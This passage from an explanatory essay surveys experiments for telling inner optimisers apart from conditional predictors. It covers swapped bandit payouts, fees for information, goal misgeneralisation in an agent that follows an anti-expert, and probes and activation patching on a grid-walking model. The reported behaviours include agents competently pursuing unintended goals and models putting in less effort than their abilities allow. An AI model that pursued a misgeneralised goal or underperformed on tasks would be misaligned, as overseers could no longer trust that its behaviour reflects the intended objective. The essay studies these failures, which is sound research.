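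The gap also depends on the demonstrators. If they started with poor habits and moved to the better arm as payouts came in, an accurate predictor would switch too, as in Algorithm Distillation, and could end up close to 0.70. An experiment that trained a predictor on players with fixed habits, and an agent on its own improving play, would therefore change both the data and the training signal. For the same reason, a language model that moves to the better arm may only be continuing the kind of record in which people make that switch.

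### Five ways to pull the two apart

The table compares an imitator of the demonstrators, which is one kind of conditional model, with an inner optimiser whose objective is the payout. The fourth column gives the question each test helps to answer: whether the network learns, optimises, or aims at an outcome in the world.

| Test | Conditional model | Inner optimiser | Question | How it could mislead |
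|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the reward by swapping the arms' payouts | Keeps the demonstrators' habits | Changes arm once the results show the swap | Learning, outcome | "Stay with what pays" also changes arm |
| Charge for information | Buys as often as the demonstrators did | Buys only while it is worth the price | Optimising | A memorised formula can set the same limit |
| Change who chose the past actions | Treats them as it did in training | Ignores choices made without knowledge | Learning | The result may only reflect whose actions were in the training data |
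| Separate two goals that coincided in training | Follows the most familiar cue | Competently pursues one of the goals | Outcome | A habit can look like a goal |
| Edit a suspected inner objective | Changes a few outputs, or breaks down | Makes good plans for the new objective | Optimising | The edit may have changed a cue or an instruction |

### Swapping the payouts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the first test central by defining an agent as something that would change its policy if what it did had different effects. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and on a quarter of moves the mouse slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the cheese were usually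 on the left instead, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, a mouse that is an agent would go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

The paper turns this into a procedure. Researchers change one feature of the world at a time and check whether the system's decision rule changes. They can also separate means from ends by breaking the link between them. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and objectives, assuming, among other things, that agents always respond in the best possible way.

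A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater cooled the room. The thermostat and its designers, taken as one system, pass because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, since retraining would produce a different policy but the frozen one will not adapt.

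The bandit agents seem to be an exception, if researchers allow them a whole episode to find out what has changed. Their weights are frozen, but after the arms' payouts are swapped, they should change arms in response to the new results. A predictor trained on improving players should do the same, while the predictor that copies fixed habits should not. Passing the test therefore requires some way to learn about consequences, but a network can do this by counting wins and losses.

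A slow response can also mislead researchers. An ideal player that assumes constant payouts starts with a lead of eight results for the arm that has just become worse. Each further pull of that arm reduces the lead by 0.4 on average, so the player needs about 20 pulls before the evidence is balanced. A researcher who stopped after ten would wrongly conclude that the player wasn't seeking reward. With a language model, researchers could reverse the reward by saying in the prompt that low scores are now better, but, as with reversed labels, the model may already have learned both versions of the task.

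### Paying for a measurement

The second test uses the earlier game, in which a safe arm pays 0.5 and an uncertain arm has a 0.4 probability of always paying 1 and otherwise never pays. With $n$ pulls left, trying the uncertain arm first raises the expected total by $0.2n - 0.3$. It is therefore worth paying a one-off fee of up to 1.7 for the first try with ten pulls left, but only up to 0.1 with two. An optimiser given the fee would not try the uncertain arm above these limits, even if there had been no fees in training. A network trained with many different fees could have learned the formula, so the informative cases are fees and game lengths outside the training range.

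Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied something similar. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities for a given goal, and measure it by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\max}] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_0$ is the result of random choices, and $R_{\max}$ is the best result possible with the model's own capabilities. A weak model can therefore get a full score by doing its best.

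In one of their tasks, the models had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest tower they could. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the models could measure each one as often as they liked, with a random error of about 10 per cent. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks would average 15 centimetres. If a model could measure well enough to average 17.3 centimetres but only averaged 16.5, its score would be $1.5/2.3$, or 0.65. To estimate each model's capability, the researchers had it measure single blocks as a separate task, then simulated the towers it could have built with that accuracy.

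Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, fell short of a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full use of their abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

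These models evidently did not decide how much to measure purely by how much it would help the tower, which is evidence against a strong inner objective of building the tallest one, but not against other objectives. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, so a model could have been giving up some height to finish sooner. An imitator would also measure too little if people in its training text seldom measure a block more than once or twice. Varying an explicit penalty for measuring would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this. A large number of measurements doesn't prove that a model was being careful either, because the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same one. All eight models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

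### A fast learner with a bad guide

An agent can learn quickly with frozen weights and still pursue the wrong thing. Rohin Shah, who had found the bandit results unsurprising in 2020, published an example with Varma and other DeepMind colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They studied an agent in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. In each episode, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere, lost reward for a wrong one, and could observe its past rewards.

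During training, the world sometimes contained an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order, and continue alone. This is inner learning because the order was new each time.

The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Training had rewarded the agent only for visiting the right spheres, but following the expert, whenever one was present, had worked equally well. The agent could observe the penalties, so it had all the information it needed to stop following the anti-expert.

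The experiment combines two of the tests: it changes who chose the actions that the agent watches, and it separates following a bot from earning reward, which went together in training. It also shows that a network trained on reward can still misplace its trust in someone else's choices. Self-delusion is a similar mistake, in which a predictor trusts its own choices too much. Better training data can help in both cases, and the anti-expert problem might go away if the agent trained with a wider range of bots.

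Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. When the researchers flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities failed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes another case, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level instead. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented that mistake.

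Their definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal, and one of their examples suggests why that matters. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every expression had exactly two unknown letters, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first replied, "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values.

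Gopher behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question. It was not trained with reinforcement learning, and conditional prediction easily explains the behaviour, since a question came first in every example. The agent that followed the anti-expert may also have been applying a fixed rule. The same failure can therefore occur in a predictor and in an agent without either having an inner objective.

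More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, separated goals in a reasoning model by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves, but three quarters of them were towards the key.

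This resembles the link-breaking procedure. A planner values the key only as a means, so the key should lose all its appeal once the door is gone. It lost most of its appeal, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that the rest came from training text in which keys usually signal progress in a game. If so, the model was partly working towards the stated goal and partly continuing a familiar pattern.

### Scoring behaviour from outside

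Other researchers have tried to reduce the evidence for a goal to a single number. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device reacts to its inputs by a fixed, possibly noisy, rule. An agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If $M_A$ is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour and $M_D$ is the probability under the device descriptions, then with equal prior odds

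$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_A}{M_A + M_D}$$

The researchers applied this method to a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. They defined a device as something that could react only to the square in front of it and its last move, and an agent as something that headed for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device description was much more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it changed course from one balloon to another, it counted as an agent only if the researchers allowed agents to change their goals.

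This measure explicitly concerns which description suits an observer. Orseau and colleagues say it is very natural to describe the part of AlphaGo that suggests moves, without the program's tree search, as an agent. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. That description may be the best way to predict its moves, but it doesn't show whether the network searches internally.

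Kenton and colleagues add that the comparison reveals little in simple settings, where every policy already has a short description. In a two-armed bandit, for example, "pull the arm that has done better" is about as short as "maximise the payout".

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a particular utility function $U$. They don't assume that it does so perfectly. Their model of its choices is

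$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the system favours actions with high expected utility. For a single choice between $k$ actions, the score is

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big] - \log\frac{1}{k}$$

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying by a sign would correct this.

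In the matched pair, the reward learner scores close to 0.69 for payouts. The predictor's score depends on which episodes the researchers use. If the favourite is always the worse arm, the predictor scores 0.19, although payouts don't affect its output. If the favourite is the better arm half the time, the only single $\beta$ that fits is zero, and the predictor correctly scores 0. A predictor of players who improve would score nearly as high as the reward learner, since the measure depends only on behaviour.

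MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero on their measure for anything its choices can't affect. A text predictor in base training therefore scores zero for the rest of the document, which its predictions don't change. When a model generates text, it does control its own words, but they are still the wrong target, because any fixed choice of words perfectly "optimises" a utility function that rewards exactly those words. Researchers would need to name some effect beyond the text, such as whether a reader agrees to something, and a low score might only mean that they had named the wrong effect.

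The score can't always distinguish means from ends either. If an agent can affect a result only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the result. Kenton and colleagues suggest breaking the link between the step and the result, which could show which one is the end.

### Can behaviour settle it?

An obvious objection is that Hubinger and colleagues define inner optimisation by internal structure, not behaviour. For any finite set of tests, a large enough table of responses would produce the same behaviour as an optimiser. MacDermott and colleagues similarly concede that methods that look inside networks could have advantages once they mature.

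The objection is right that experiments can't prove which process a network uses, but they can still count against particular alternatives, as the bandit scores did against the greedy rule. If a network responds correctly to fees outside its training range, it is unlikely to be using a table of memorised responses, because training would not have supplied entries for those fees. It could still be using either search or some general formula. Behaviour alone can't distinguish between these unless search would have some other observable effect, as when the Sokoban agent did better after extra time to compute.

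Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither a model's behaviour nor its internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to detect it.

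This is weak evidence about inner objectives. The networks sorted points into classes and had no options to compare, so by the 2019 definition there was no goal for the probes to find. The probes also examined raw weights, whereas the most informative studies of planning examined activations while a network worked on a problem.

Their conceptual argument is stronger. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or just not to be hungry. Each possibility suggests others, so no list of experiments can exclude them all. But this mainly makes it hard to say exactly what a system's goal is. Researchers can study a network's computation to find out whether it forms several routes and drops the blocked ones, without first identifying its goal.

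### Editing the objective

Arghal and colleagues tried to relate the same grid-walking model's goals to its internal activations. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations just before the model began to reason. The best probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

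That figure needs some caution because two of the four moves on an open grid are often optimal, so a mistaken move can match an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 per cent against 82.5, so the reconstruction evidently misses some of what guides the model.

The researchers also patched in activations from grids where they had moved the model or the goal. Patching a single layer had no effect. The model's choice of move changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, and any conditional model would respond to that. So the result can't show whether the model has a separate objective that it uses to choose moves. The failure of the smaller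 patches doesn't show that it lacks one either, because an objective might be spread over many layers.

An edit to the network would be convincing evidence of inner optimisation if it changed what the network aims for but left its knowledge and skill intact. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner with two parts, a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. If the model of what is rewarding is wrong, improving the model of the world can make matters worse, because the planner gets better at achieving the wrong thing. Researchers could instead leave the world model alone, change the suspected objective, and check whether the network makes competent plans for the new objective in situations where it has never pursued it.

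The matched pair can't provide such evidence in a bandit game, because reversing either an inner objective or the last step of a simple rule that compares two counts would make the reward learner pull the worse arm. The two possibilities would be easier to tell apart in Sokoban. Changing which square counts as a target should alter a planner's whole route before its first push, even on boards with unfamiliar walls. If a predictor trained on the same records responded in the same way, as the chess network suggests it might, then the search would not be due to the training signal.

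Holding the data fixed is much harder in such a long game. The reward learner's training has to correct for the demonstrator's probability of making a whole sequence of moves. If the demonstrator makes each of 20 moves with probability 0.5, one record gets a weight of $2^{20}$, or about a million, and a few lucky games dominate the result. The practical alternative is to let the agent learn from its own play and train the predictor on the agent's records. The researchers would have to use only records made after the agent had stopped improving, because a predictor trained on earlier records could also learn to improve.
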